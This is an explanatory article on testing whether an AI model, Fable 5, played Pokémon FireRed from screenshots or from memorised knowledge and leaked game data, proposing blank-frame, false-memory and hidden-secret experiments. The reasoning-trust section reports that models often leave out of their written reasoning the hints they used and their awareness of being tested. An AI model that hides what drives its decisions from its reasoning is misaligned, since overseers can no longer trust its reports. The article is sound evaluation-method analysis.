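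qingze concludes that the model's memory supplied the overall route and its vision handled the small steps. The notes support the part about the route. The log can't show how the credit should be divided, since Fable 5 also found the gap in the ledge by looking and trying. qingze later took the harness to less familiar games to investigate this.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

The run log contains two kinds of writing, which are not equally good evidence. Fable 5 wrote the notes itself, and the harness saved them word for word. The passages that qingze calls "thinking chains" are summaries of Fable 5's reasoning written by another model, as Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains. No setting returns the original reasoning.

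This makes the parcel the strongest finding in the log, because the name is in the notes, while the passage about the trainer and his shorts is from a summary. The summarising model has probably also read about FireRed, and it could have added "Route 3" or replaced a Chinese name with an English one. There is no sign that it did, but a checker can't rule it out. qingze's word counts mix the notes with the summaries, so a recount should use only text that Fable 5 wrote. The notes that Hu quotes contain "Brock" and "Pewter City", which is enough to show that Fable 5 itself used English names.

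A checker can't get the original reasoning by asking Fable 5 to write it out in its replies. Anthropic warns that such a request may be refused.

Even the original text would not be a reliable record of how the model reached a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that wrongly calculated one side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step. Something must have corrected the error, but the written steps don't mention it. In Pokémon, a model could describe a door in the wrong place and still press the right buttons.

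Anthropic studied omissions of this kind in 2025. Researchers added a hint about the answer to a question, checked whether the hint changed the model's answer, and then looked for any mention of it in the model's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one. This figure comes from an older model and a different task, so it can't be used as an error rate for Fable 5.

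Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, doesn't always put into words its awareness of being tested or graded. Its reasoning text is also somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

A log in which the model never mentions a walkthrough is therefore weak evidence that it isn't using one. A model can draw on what it learned without writing it down. Fable 5 might turn north because it remembers where Viridian City is, but write only that the path continues north. In the FireRed run it averaged 257 tokens per turn, including its reasoning, notes and button presses, which left little room for long recollections.

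The text is still useful. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating a model's reasoning less as a story about itself and more as a scratchpad it can use for memory and planning. That description fits the Pokémon notes very well, because the harness deletes everything else and the model has to work from what it wrote.

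In the parcel example, the name appeared in the notes before the game displayed it, so the model must have got it from somewhere else. That inference doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. But when a passage says the model is trying to recall a trainer's team, it describes an internal process that nobody can check from the log.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

qingze had anticipated the problem. In capital letters, the instructions introduced a critical rule that the model must not rely on its memorised knowledge of Pokémon games. It was to trust only the current screenshot and its notes. Fable 5 wrote down the parcel errand anyway.

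The instruction had a loophole because it also required the model to believe the screen over its memory whenever the two conflicted. This suggests that the model could use its memory as long as it checked. The model did roughly this with the rival's choice, which it confirmed on the next screen. The model had to trust its notes too, so a remembered fact was permitted once the model had written it down.

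There was no matching run without the instruction, so nobody can say whether it reduced the use of memory. The instruction may have affected how models write about their memory. K3, which played under the same rule, wrote that it shouldn't over-rely on memory but still predicted the parcel.

Research on forecasting suggests why a stricter instruction would probably not have solved the problem. Researchers who test models on past events sometimes tell a model to pretend that its knowledge stops at an earlier date.

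*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three models could follow an instruction to forget what they knew after a set date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something the model was supposed to forget, but only about 19.2% of the time when the forgotten event mattered indirectly. One indirect question asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with the model's knowledge set to end in 2018. The right answer was 2020, the scheduled year, because the model was not supposed to know about the pandemic that delayed the Games.

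A model playing FireRed mostly uses its knowledge indirectly. For example, it only has to decide whether to visit the shop, and it can choose correctly without ever naming the parcel the clerk will hand over.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether a model's predictions still benefited from knowledge it had been told not to use. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events from before the models' training ended and others about later events, which the models could not have known about. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy.

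The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had an average error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended earlier, had an error of 0.204. On this scale, 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The two models were about equally good on questions whose answers neither could have known, so greater skill doesn't explain DeepSeek's advantage.

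They also searched the models' written reasoning for references to events after the cutoff date. Over 98% of the reasoning contained none, but the gap remained. Similarly, a model playing FireRed could obey an instruction not to mention walkthroughs and still use knowledge that its log doesn't show.

The two studies' results differ for models that reason at length before answering. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of the indirect questions, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. Li and colleagues found a larger remaining gap for reasoning models than for other models.

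Both results may be right, because the studies measured different things. The earlier one scored whether a model gave the answer an ignorant person would give, while Li and colleagues scored whether the model's knowledge still helped it. A model can be good at acting ignorant once it has identified the fact it should suppress, but still benefit from facts it hasn't identified. Neither study included Fable 5 or a game, so their percentages don't apply to FireRed.

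As qingze points out, recognising a dialogue box or a health bar also requires knowledge from training, so a model that perfectly obeyed a rule against using that knowledge could not play. The rule would have to separate knowledge of how such games work from knowledge of this game's map and plot, and the model would have to keep the two apart in every decision. It is easier to change the game so that the remembered route no longer works.

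## Controlled tests that change what the agent sees

An experiment can show how a model would have played with different information, which a log can't. The tester keeps the model and the game the same, changes one source of information, and checks whether the play changes with it. If an agent's choices follow a value that exists only in the emulator's memory, that value is reaching the agent somehow, regardless of how the developer describes the harness or what the model writes about its reasoning.

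Each trial also has to start with the same instructions, tools, notes and saved game. The trials can be short. Fifty trials of 20 turns would cost about $37 at the 3.7 cents a turn that qingze paid.

A model doesn't always make the same choice when given identical input. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues had models steer simulated vehicles by looking at pictures. One model's answer changed in 79% of cases when the researchers sent the same picture twice, and in 77% when they replaced the picture with plain grey, so the second figure isn't evidence that the model relied on the picture. A tester therefore needs some trials in which nothing changes, to see how much the model varies by itself.

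Four tests of this kind would suit a Pokémon harness:

| Test | Expected if the model relies on the screenshot | Expected if it uses hidden game data |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or old frames | Play breaks down or fits the old scene | Play still fits the current scene |
| True frames, false memory values | Play stays the same | Play follows the false values |
| State text added or removed | Added text often helps | Text that repeats the leaked data changes little |
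| A secret redrawn at every start | Right as often as chance | Right more often than chance |

### Blank and old frames

In the simplest test, the harness sends a plain grey image instead of the screenshot. An agent that needs the screenshot should soon walk into walls. If it keeps turning at the right places in a cave whose layout it hasn't learned, it has another source of information. The harness could also send the screenshot from 20 turns earlier. An agent that relies on the screenshot might then try to talk to someone who has since walked away.

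In real-time games, an agent acts on old frames even when no tester supplies them. In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-6.1 Sol play browser games from the screen. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to answer, so each move was based on a scene that was already seconds old. With the VISTA harness, it succeeded on 84.1% of tasks in the GameWorld benchmark when the game paused for each answer, but on 42.9% when the game kept running. Old frames don't explain the whole drop, because a running game also limits how many moves a slow player can make.

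A model can keep playing on blank frames without a leak. It may know the place from its training or its notes, or it may have queued its next moves before the picture disappeared. Zhao and colleagues also let the model write small programs that played for up to two minutes. Programs that couldn't read the screen while running won 78 tasks, compared with 83 for programs that could. The model had seen the game before it wrote the programs, so they usually didn't need to read the screen as well.

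Robots can also succeed without camera images when the layout is fixed. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested a robot controller on four sets of simulated tasks, with and without those images. In both cases, the controller had its instructions and the position of the robot's arm. The paper reports that removing the images cut success from 85.2% to 31.8% on the set with long tasks, but success stayed between 82% and 96% on the other three. The first rooms in FireRed are the same in every copy, so a tester should blank the frames somewhere less predictable.

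A blank image can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with navigation. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), adding a blank image to each of 100 harmless written requests raised a small model's refusals from 44 to 81. In the driving experiments, one model gave unreadable answers to 54 of 144 blank frames and 1 of 144 real ones, but its readable decisions didn't differ between the two. If a FireRed harness treats an unreadable answer as no button press, the character will stand still, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model had been navigating by sight.

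The choice of score matters too. In one driving simulator, a blind policy that always slowed down travelled 15.7% farther than a scripted controller that knew the true positions of the other cars. The blind policy crashed in 3.1% of its episodes, compared with 37.5% for the controller. The controller was weak, but the result shows that an agent can score well without sight. In Pokémon, pressing A repeatedly gets a player through most dialogue and some easy battles, so the tester should score decisions that this kind of habit would get wrong, such as which way to turn at a junction.

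De Curtò and colleagues used eight versions of each input to find out what in the picture mattered: the true frame, a repeat of it, the grey image, random coloured pixels, another frame from the same scenario, a frame from a different scenario, no image, and a mirrored frame. A model that judged direction by sight should have swapped left and right when given the mirrored frame. Of six models the researchers ran on their own hardware, the best did so in only 13.4% of its directional decisions.

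They also wrote a conventional program that measured distances from the same pictures, and it made the swap every time. The models therefore failed even though the pictures contained enough information. A test with mirrored Pokémon screenshots would need a similar check, and the tester should avoid screens with text because mirroring makes text hard to read.

### Models that answer questions about missing pictures

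Many models describe pictures they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other frontier models they tested confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

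Four frontier models also kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six well-known benchmarks without the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. The accuracy of seven open models fell to near chance when the image was missing. The difference between the results is probably due in large part to the questions. Those in the paper's main benchmark are about whether a particular object is in a photograph, and their wording contains few clues, whereas a medical question may mention symptoms that narrow down the answer.

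The result of a blank-frame test of FireRed could depend on where in the game it is run, because the model may remember some locations from training. In the bedroom where the game begins, a model might write that it sees the stairs and then walk to them because it remembers the room. A much better time to test is after a random battle in the middle of a cave, when the model can't tell from its training where the character is standing. In both cases, the tester should score the button presses and ignore the descriptions, since these models often describe a room confidently without a picture.

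The tester should also consider whether to tell the model that the frames are blank. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they said nothing. An unannounced blank frame therefore gives a better estimate of how well the model can play blind, which is the level its play must exceed to be evidence of a leak.

Covering part of the picture is a weaker test than removing the whole picture. When Lan and colleagues randomly discarded three quarters of the image data, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%. When they edited photographs to replace an object with an unrelated one, six models still said the original was there in 27% to 63% of cases, probably because the rest of the scene suggested it. Likewise, a Pokémon agent that walks towards a door the tester has painted over may be inferring the door's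 location from the rest of the building rather than reading it from the game's memory.

A model that gives similar answers with and without a picture may still have used the picture when it had it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls this comparison a "behavioral proxy" because the output alone can't show what the model relied on. If a model in a Pokémon harness plays about as well when its screenshots are replaced with blank frames, that is a reason to suspect it ignores the screenshots, but not proof.

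### True frames with false memory values

A more direct test falsifies what the harness reads from memory but leaves the screenshots unchanged. The tester puts a small program between the emulator and the harness. The game runs normally, but the program always reports the character's position as three tiles too far east. It could also report a wall as floor.

If the tester substitutes false coordinates, a vision-only agent will play as before, apart from its ordinary variation, because nothing it receives has changed. An agent with a coordinate leak may write down the wrong position, miss doors by three tiles or try to walk through the wall. These errors would point to a leak rather than knowledge from training, since no walkthrough contains the invented position.

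The earlier audit uses recorded frames and random memory values to check whether hidden data enters the messages. In this test the model plays live, so the results show whether the data affects its play. The test also works when a navigation tool uses the hidden data. If the tool plans a route on the false map, the character will walk into a wall even though the model never saw a coordinate.

The tester must give the false values only to the harness, because writing them into the game's own memory would change the game and therefore the screenshots. The values must also be plausible, because absurd ones might crash the harness. If a harness uses memory only to decide when a dialogue has finished, false values may make it take screenshots too early. The model would then play worse even though the harness isn't leaking coordinates or other map data to it.

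A capable model may also notice that the text contradicts the picture and trust the picture. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that relying on outdated text instead of the current frame accounted for 22.4% of observed failures in the two weaker model settings it examined, and 4.9% in the two stronger ones. So even if Fable 5 ignored a false coordinate, the harness could still be leaking game information. The tester should give false text about things the picture can't contradict, such as what lies just outside the frame.

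The driving study shows how much a tool with hidden data can do. In one experiment, a model chose general intentions for a small rover, such as going left or stopping, and a conventional controller carried them out. The controller received the true positions of obstacles from the simulator, and the rover never crashed in 25 test worlds. With random intentions, the rover also never crashed, and it reached the goal in 14 worlds, compared with 8 when the model chose.

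In a harder set of 32 episodes, the controller crashed twice when it had the obstacle positions and 31 times when it didn't. Someone who saw only the first experiment might have credited the model with avoiding the obstacles.

Researchers can also substitute true values for an agent's own estimates to find out what it lacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, did this with an agent that played Pac-Man from screenshots and limited feedback about game events. A safety check rejected every move it tested in 292 of 431 recorded situations. When the researchers gave the check the ghosts' true directions of movement, the number fell to 92. More precise positions made no difference. The situations came from only four games, and nobody replayed them with the true values, so the result doesn't show how many more games the agent would have won.

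The same method would help a tester decide which value to falsify first in FireRed. Knowing the layout of a dark cave could save the agent hundreds of turns, while the position of a wandering character may matter little.

### State text added or removed

Developers who disclose that their harness sends the model text about the game state can measure how much that text helps by removing it. *Orak* (2025), a video game benchmark, includes Pokémon Red. GPT-4o scored 38.9 on that game with text alone and 41.7 with text and images, so the images added very little. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, scored 75.0, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.3. Models in that set-up could play largely by reading the text, so a high score was hardly evidence that a model could interpret the screen.

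If a harness supposedly sends no state text, the tester adds some, such as the character's position and a list of walkable tiles. If the model then plays much faster, it probably wasn't getting that information before. If the added text makes no difference, the harness may already have supplied the data, the model may have read the screen well enough without it, or the model may be unable to use the text.

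Fu and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. Their harness adds short notices when the player scores or loses a life. Without the notices, Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on two of four Atari games. In Breakout, its average score fell from 2.3 to 1.5, sometimes because it failed to recognise that it had to serve a new ball. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant difference on any of the four.

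More text can also make play worse. The same researchers took 28 cases in which a model had misjudged where things were and asked it again. It made such a mistake in 39.3% of cases when given the full history of frames and text, but in 10.7% when given only the current frame. Adding a long state description to every message may therefore crowd out the current frame with old information and hide the benefit of the data.

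Text also changes the form of the information, and many models find a written list of positions easier to use than an image. *Lmgame Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues) describes a harness that can get its text either from the game's internal state or from a model that describes the screenshot. Comparing the two in FireRed would separate the benefit of hidden data from the benefit of written text, because only text from the internal state would contain facts that the screenshot doesn't show.

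PlayScriptBench, a test in which 13 models wrote programs to play 16 browser games, shows the largest effect of removing true state data. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the task as perceiving the game "from pixels alone". But by default, they measure a program's strategy with a reference module that supplies the game's true state, to separate planning from perception.

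Replacing this module with the models' own code for reading the screen cut GPT-5.6 Luna's strategy score from 0.255 to 0.013, and that of Qwen 3.6 Plus, the best strategist, from 0.600 to 0.052. A score of 1 is the best result any tested model achieved on each game. GPT-5.6 Luna's screen-reading code was about 79% accurate, so even a fairly good reading of the screen wasn't enough to play well.

The paper also compares Qwen's programs, which scored 0.600 when given the true state, with the model playing directly from the screen, which scored 0.357. Tong and colleagues point out that the two conditions had different access to the state. When the programs relied on their own reading of the screen, they scored 0.052, far below direct play. A reader who saw only the 0.600 and 0.357 scores would wrongly conclude that the programs play better from pixels.

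### A secret redrawn at every start

The cleanest test uses a fact that the model can't know from training and can't see. The tester picks eight spots that look like ordinary ground and modifies the game to hide an item in one of them at random each time a new game starts. The tester tells the agent that one of the eight spots contains the item, asks it to get there as quickly as possible, and records only which spot it visits first.

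Suppose the agent goes to the right spot first in 6 of 10 trials. By chance, it would be right 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times on average. The probability of six or more is

P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × (1/8)ᵏ × (7/8)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10,

which comes to about 0.0005, or once in 2,000 such experiments. A leak is a much better explanation than luck, provided that the tester fixed the number of trials and the way of scoring them in advance. Someone who tries many different secrets and reports only the most striking one will find a rare result sooner or later.

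Trained knowledge can't produce this result, because the game chooses the spot long after the model's training ended and doesn't take account of anything in it. An agent may still have habits. It might always start in the north-west corner because games often hide things there, or visit the nearest spot first. If it chooses spot s with probability c(s) and has no information about the draw, its chance of being right is

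c(1) × 1/8 + c(2) × 1/8 + … + c(8) × 1/8 = 1/8,

since the eight probabilities add up to 1. Every strategy does equally well, including the strategy of a model that has memorised every guide to FireRed.

This calculation fails if the agent can learn the result of the draw some other way. The tester should check that the eight versions produce identical pictures until the agent reaches a spot. The save file's name must not contain the answer, the way the experiment's name partly did in CausalGame. The harness has to delete the agent's notes between trials, and anyone who can send the agent messages must not know the location.

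Drawing a new secret for each attempt prevents an agent from learning it by trial and error. In AutoPILOT, agents could restart a game after losing. In the games that punish inaction, GPT-6.1 Sol won 11.7% of episodes without a restart and 54.2% with up to 20 restarts. Some of that gain comes from having more chances, but an agent that had once found a fixed hiding place could also go straight back to it.

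If the agent does no better than chance, the leak may still exist. Let u be the share of trials in which the agent knows the answer from a leak and uses it. In the other trials it guesses, so its chance of being right is

q = u + (1 − u)/8.

An agent that uses a leak in one trial out of five has a success rate of q = 0.3. Suppose a tester treats four or more successes out of ten as evidence of a leak. An agent without a leak would reach that threshold by chance only 2.7% of the time, but the test would miss the agent with the leak about 65% of the time.

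A null result only sets an upper limit on u. With 95% confidence, that limit is about 0.31 after one success in ten trials and about 0.07 after 12 successes in 100. More trials lower the limit but never bring it to zero.

The limit also applies only to the kind of fact the tester hid. A harness could mark walkable ground without revealing where items are, so a tester who suspects this would need to hide a different fact, such as which of several identical-looking passages is open. The null result also doesn't mean much unless the agent would have used the information. The tester can check this by telling the agent the right spot in some trials. If it still goes elsewhere, the test can't detect a leak.

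Nobody appears to have run this test on a Pokémon harness. It would require someone to run Anthropic's harness on a modified game, but Anthropic would not need to explain how the harness works. This test differs from tests with altered maps, which show how much a model depends on what it learned in training.

### AlphaStar with and without a camera

DeepMind made a comparison of this kind with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest. The version DeepMind presented in January 2019 received information about all visible units on the map at once, although, like a human, it couldn't see enemy units beyond the range of its own units. It had beaten two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each.

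DeepMind then trained a version that had to choose where to point the camera and could see and act only within that view. It was almost as strong as the earlier version on the company's internal rating. But in a live exhibition game, MaNa beat a prototype of it that had trained for only seven days.

The public games are weak evidence that the wider view was decisive. The version with that view won ten games, but the other version lost the only public game it played, and its short training may have mattered. DeepMind's internal rating, which compares the versions over more games, suggests that the wider view gave little advantage. Later in 2019, a version with a camera-like view reached the game's Grandmaster league and ranked above 99.8% of active human players, so the camera limit didn't prevent very strong play.

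Both versions of AlphaStar received lists of units and their properties from an interface to the game instead of pixels. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, also received thousands of numbers from a game interface instead of pictures. DeepMind and OpenAI both said so publicly. These results are evidence about planning and control, but they don't show that a program could have extracted the same facts from the screen.

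### What recent screen-only studies measured

Newer studies of play from the screen usually use the game's internal state only for scoring. AutoPILOT's test set has 120 browser games, and the evaluator judges success from data the agent never receives. Zhao and colleagues also tested two players without a model. One did nothing and won none of the games, while the other pressed random controls as fast as it could and won 5.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol won 68.6% in real time with AutoPILOT and 38.3% with VISTA.

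The two baselines rule out the possibility that most of these games can be won without skill. A Pokémon study could use the same baselines. Random button presses would show how many of the study's milestones an agent can reach without understanding anything.

The same model produced both 68.6% and 38.3%, so the difference doesn't measure better sight. AutoPILOT lets the model write programs that keep playing from the screen between its answers. The harness also uses the game's state to notify the model when a game restarts or waits for a choice. These notices are minor, and Zhao and colleagues disclose them, but they mean the harness isn't strictly vision-only under the definition used for Pokémon here.

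AtariBench makes a similar exception by giving notices about points and lost lives. Fu and colleagues tested nine models on 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game, and paused the game while the model thought. A player that acted at random ranked near the bottom. In separate questions about short sequences of frames, the models recognised objects and their positions with 61% to 100% accuracy, but judged movement correctly only 47% to 74% of the time. Weak Atari scores wouldn't rule out success in FireRed, which depends much less on fast movement.

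The Pac-Man study tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in several arrangements and is unusually clear in listing the information each part of the system could use. The headline success rate, 62 of 64 games on one map, comes from an arrangement in which the harness used the game's internal state to propose routes and reject dangerous ones. In the screenshot-based arrangement, the exact positions and the hidden map were available only for scoring and diagnosis.

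Even there, the agent received reports of how far it had moved. In Pokémon, such reports would break the vision-only condition because a program could add up the movements to track the character's position.

Wang and colleagues also used the private state to find out how an error began. The agent once misread Pac-Man's position by one cell, assumed that cell must be open ground, and changed it from wall to floor in its stored map. It read the next position correctly, but the wall stayed missing from the map. Without the true map, a viewer might have blamed the agent's later route on poor planning. A FireRed tester who kept the true map for scoring could trace the same kind of mistake back to the frame where the model made it.

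| Study | Games | What the player receives besides frames | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 120 browser games | Clock, remaining budget, notices of restarts and choices | 68.6% of episodes won by GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Fu and colleagues | 20 Atari games | Notices of points and lost lives | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest of the general models |
| Tong and colleagues | 16 browser games | True game state in the default strategy score | Best strategy score fell from 0.600 to 0.052 without it |
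| Wang and colleagues | Pac-Man | Reports of movement, pickups and deaths in the screenshot arrangement | True ghost directions cut blocked situations from 292 to 92 of 431 |

### From VideoGameBench to current models

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) was one of the strictest tests of play from raw screenshots in 2025. It banned overlays and any data from the game's memory, and gave models only the frames and a basic description of the goals and controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing an average of 0.48% across the benchmark's ten games, the figure mentioned earlier. It completed 1.6% in a smaller version that paused the game while waiting for the model's response. Each model played each game once.

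The scoring also used the frames rather than the game's memory. A program compared them with pictures from walkthrough videos and recorded the furthest point that matched. This is less precise than reading badges from the game's memory, but it removes one possible source of a leak, and an outsider could apply it to any complete recording of a FireRed run.

Zhang and colleagues point to a comparison that is close to a controlled test. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely progressed in Pokémon Crystal under their rules, but it finished Pokémon Blue, a similar game, with Joel Zhang's harness. They attribute the difference to the extra help from that harness, which at one point included an instruction to stay on a particular floor. The games, the time limits and the treatment of the model's thinking time also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each kind of help contributed.

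Models have since improved a great deal at playing from the screen. With AutoPILOT, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 80.0% of GameWorld's 170 tasks in real time. That score isn't directly comparable with VideoGameBench's 0.48%, because GameWorld's tasks are short and VideoGameBench tests models on whole games. But that score and Fable 5's first badge in FireRed make the 2025 result a poor guide to what current models can do.

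## Games and maps the model has not learned

An audit may confirm that Fable 5 received only screenshots and its own notes, but it can't show how much of the play depended on sight. A model that remembers from its training that Viridian City is north of the starting town needs the screen only to walk there. Without that memory, it has to find the way out of town, follow the road and work out where it has arrived. A tester can prevent the model from relying on remembered routes by giving it a game or map it has never read about. If it then makes much less progress, its earlier success probably depended heavily on memory.

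Testing a model on an unfamiliar game or map doesn't detect memory reads, so the tester still has to audit the harness. A harness that prints coordinates or marks walkable ground can do the same on a new map, where the model needs the help even more. Good play may therefore come from reading the screenshots or from leaked game data. Poor play doesn't prove that the harness leaks nothing, because a model can fail to use information it has.

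Fan-made games make an accidental leak a little less likely, because many have no public documentation of where they store values in memory. For this reason, *GameBoyWorlds* can score all its short tasks without reading memory. A program compares part of the screen with a saved picture of the moment of success, such as the message announcing a new item. But a ROM hack keeps the original game's engine, so a memory reader written for the official game may still work on it.

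### Stuck on one road in Pokémon Crystal

Qingze Hu, the blogger who repeated the FireRed run, first tried a different official game. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu describes giving Fable 5 a Chinese translation of Pokémon Crystal with the same harness. The money for the session ran out after 763 turns, before the model got past Route 29, the road to Cherrygrove City. In FireRed, it had crossed Route 1 in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278.

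Fable 5 worked out that the ledges on Route 29 can only be crossed from north to south, tested the gaps between them and wrote down each failure. It also identified which city to head for and which errand to run, but it didn't predict events step by step as it had in FireRed. Hu concluded that the model's fluency depends on how detailed its memory of a game is, not on how well it sees.

Comparing 763 turns with 278 overstates the contrast. The game restarted during the session, and Hu counts three failed attempts at the road, so each attempt averaged about 250 turns, including the opening scenes. The three failures also aren't independent evidence, because the model kept its notes across restarts and one wrong note could have spoiled every later attempt.

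A quiz in *GameBoyWorlds* also raises doubts about Hu's explanation. Researchers asked four models 100 questions about each of several Pokémon games, with web search off. Claude Opus 5 answered 93% correctly for Crystal and 97% for Pokémon Red, so at least one recent Claude model knows the two games about equally well. But the questions covered events, items and which places connect, not where the gaps in a ledge are, so Fable 5 might still know Crystal's plot much better than its roads. Route 29 may also be harder to cross, and we can't tell from Hu's runs which explanation is right.

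### A fan-made game about Team Rocket

About a month after the FireRed run, Hu tested Fable 5 on Pokémon Edición Team Rocket, a Spanish ROM hack much less likely to be covered in the model's training data. Hu dates the hack to January 2026 and used a Chinese fan translation. The player joins Team Rocket, the criminal gang the player fights in FireRed, and starts at its base on Five Island. After 2,000 turns, the model was in the middle of the first mission.

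*The Brave Wanderer* compares this run with the one on FireRed. Some of the figures come straight from the logs, and others are Hu's judgement:

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket hack | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2,000 turns | $73.50 | $113.44 | Measured |
| Duration | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min | Measured |
| Tokens written by the model | 513,000 | 921,000 | Count |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 | Count of words, not of collisions |
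| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 | Count; includes some deliberate repeats |
| Times the model rewrote its notes | 68 | 66 | Count |
| Time a person would need for the same stretch | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes | Hu's estimate |
| Share of the story | About 10% | About 1% | Hu's estimate |

The model played competently in many ways. It lost to a fellow recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its creatures and won. It caught a Sentret and taught it Surf, a move that Hu says Sentret can't learn in any official game.

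The model's main difficulty was finding its way. At turn 456, it stood in front of a red-roofed building and described the building as looking like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures. At turn 1,570, a character sent the model to a chef in the Pokémon Center on that island. The model walked back to the Rocket base instead, and at turn 1,968 its notes still contained only a guess about where the Center was.

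Fable 5 had recognised the building from the picture but had no usable record of where it was. In FireRed, a model can fill such a gap with what it remembers about the town. An unfamiliar game tests exploration and note-keeping as well as vision, so slow progress in one doesn't show that the model sees badly. Hu thinks the weak point is turning pictures into a map. By the end, the model was trying to draw a map in its notes, using its own notation.

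### What else differed between the runs

Hu describes the differences between the two runs as a rough price for memorised walkthroughs. Memory probably does explain some of the gap, but several other things changed at the same time:

- The hack starts in a warehouse maze that Hu considers much harder than FireRed's first town.
- The goals differ. A player in FireRed follows a short series of errands towards a gym, while a recruit in the hack has to complete a mission for the gang.
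- Hu played each game once, so nobody knows how much the result would vary from run to run.
- The hack isn't entirely unfamiliar. Its base is a building from the official FireRed, and Fable 5 recalled that the original has doors with passwords. Hu didn't quiz the model on the hack before the run, so "zero knowledge" is an assumption.

The tenfold gap in story progress is partly due to measuring the percentages against games of different lengths. Hu measures progress in FireRed against a main story of about 25 hours, while the 1% figure for the hack is a share of a four-region game that takes 60 to 80 hours or more. Fable 5 covered what would take a human 40 to 60 minutes in the hack, which is about 2% to 3% of the 30 to 35 hours needed for the first region alone. Comparing estimated human playing time is fairer, and by that measure Fable 5 covered roughly three times as much of FireRed as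 of the hack.

The count of "blocked" also needs correcting because the model wrote much more text in the hack. The raw count rose 3.4-fold, but the rate roughly doubled, from about 0.5 per 1,000 tokens in FireRed to about 1.0 in the hack. A stuck model may write more, so dividing by the amount of text could hide part of a real difference. Neither figure measures how often the character hit a wall, which the harness can't record because it doesn't read the game's memory.

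The harness may also have changed. Before the run on Pokémon Sapphire, Hu revised the instructions about notes and button sequences. Hu says the run on the hack used the same harness as the run on FireRed and doesn't mention the revision.

If the hack run used the newer version, Sapphire is a better baseline than FireRed. Fable 5 wrote 34% more in Sapphire than in FireRed, and Hu gives the cost of the Sapphire run as $93.87. The model wrote about a third more in the hack than in Sapphire, compared with 80% more than in FireRed. The hack run cost 21% more than the Sapphire run, compared with 54% more than the FireRed run. However, the gap in progress is larger when the baseline is Sapphire, because there the model won its first badge and reached the leader of the second gym.

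Hu's test of Kimi K3 has the opposite weakness because it kept the game the same but changed the model. K3 had learned only the outline of FireRed's plot and got less far than Fable 5, which Hu takes as a sign that map memory has a major effect on progress. But K3 may also be worse at interpreting images or reasoning. Both comparisons are consistent with the idea that memory matters, but they don't show how much.

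### Rearranging a map the model knows

Hu announced a cleaner experiment as the next step, in which Fable 5 would play the official FireRed with its places secretly rearranged. The graphics, menus and battles would stay the same, but a model relying on a memorized route to Viridian City would walk in the wrong direction. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a result.

A rearranged map does more than take away a useful memory. It also makes the memory misleading, so a slower run would combine the loss of good advice with the cost of following bad advice. A tester could separate the two with three versions of the game:

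- A is the original.
- B has a rearranged map and the familiar names.
- C has the same rearranged map as B, but with new names for the towns and characters.

If T is the typical number of turns to reach a milestone, then

T(B) − T(A) = [T(C) − T(A)] + [T(B) − T(C)].

The first bracket estimates how many turns correct memory saves, and the second estimates how many false memory adds. Suppose the model needed 1,800 turns in A, 4,000 in B and 3,000 in C. It would be 2,200 turns slower in B than in A, but only 1,200 of those turns would measure the benefit of knowing the real map. The split is approximate, because the model might still recognise FireRed from its pictures in C and apply what it remembers of the plot.

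The new map might also be harder than the old one. A mirror image avoids this problem because roads keep their lengths and mazes keep the same number of dead ends. Ledges also still work, since the character still jumps down them. But mirroring swaps only east and west, so a model that remembers to go north would still be right. Testing several different rearrangements, with several runs on each, would give a more reliable answer.

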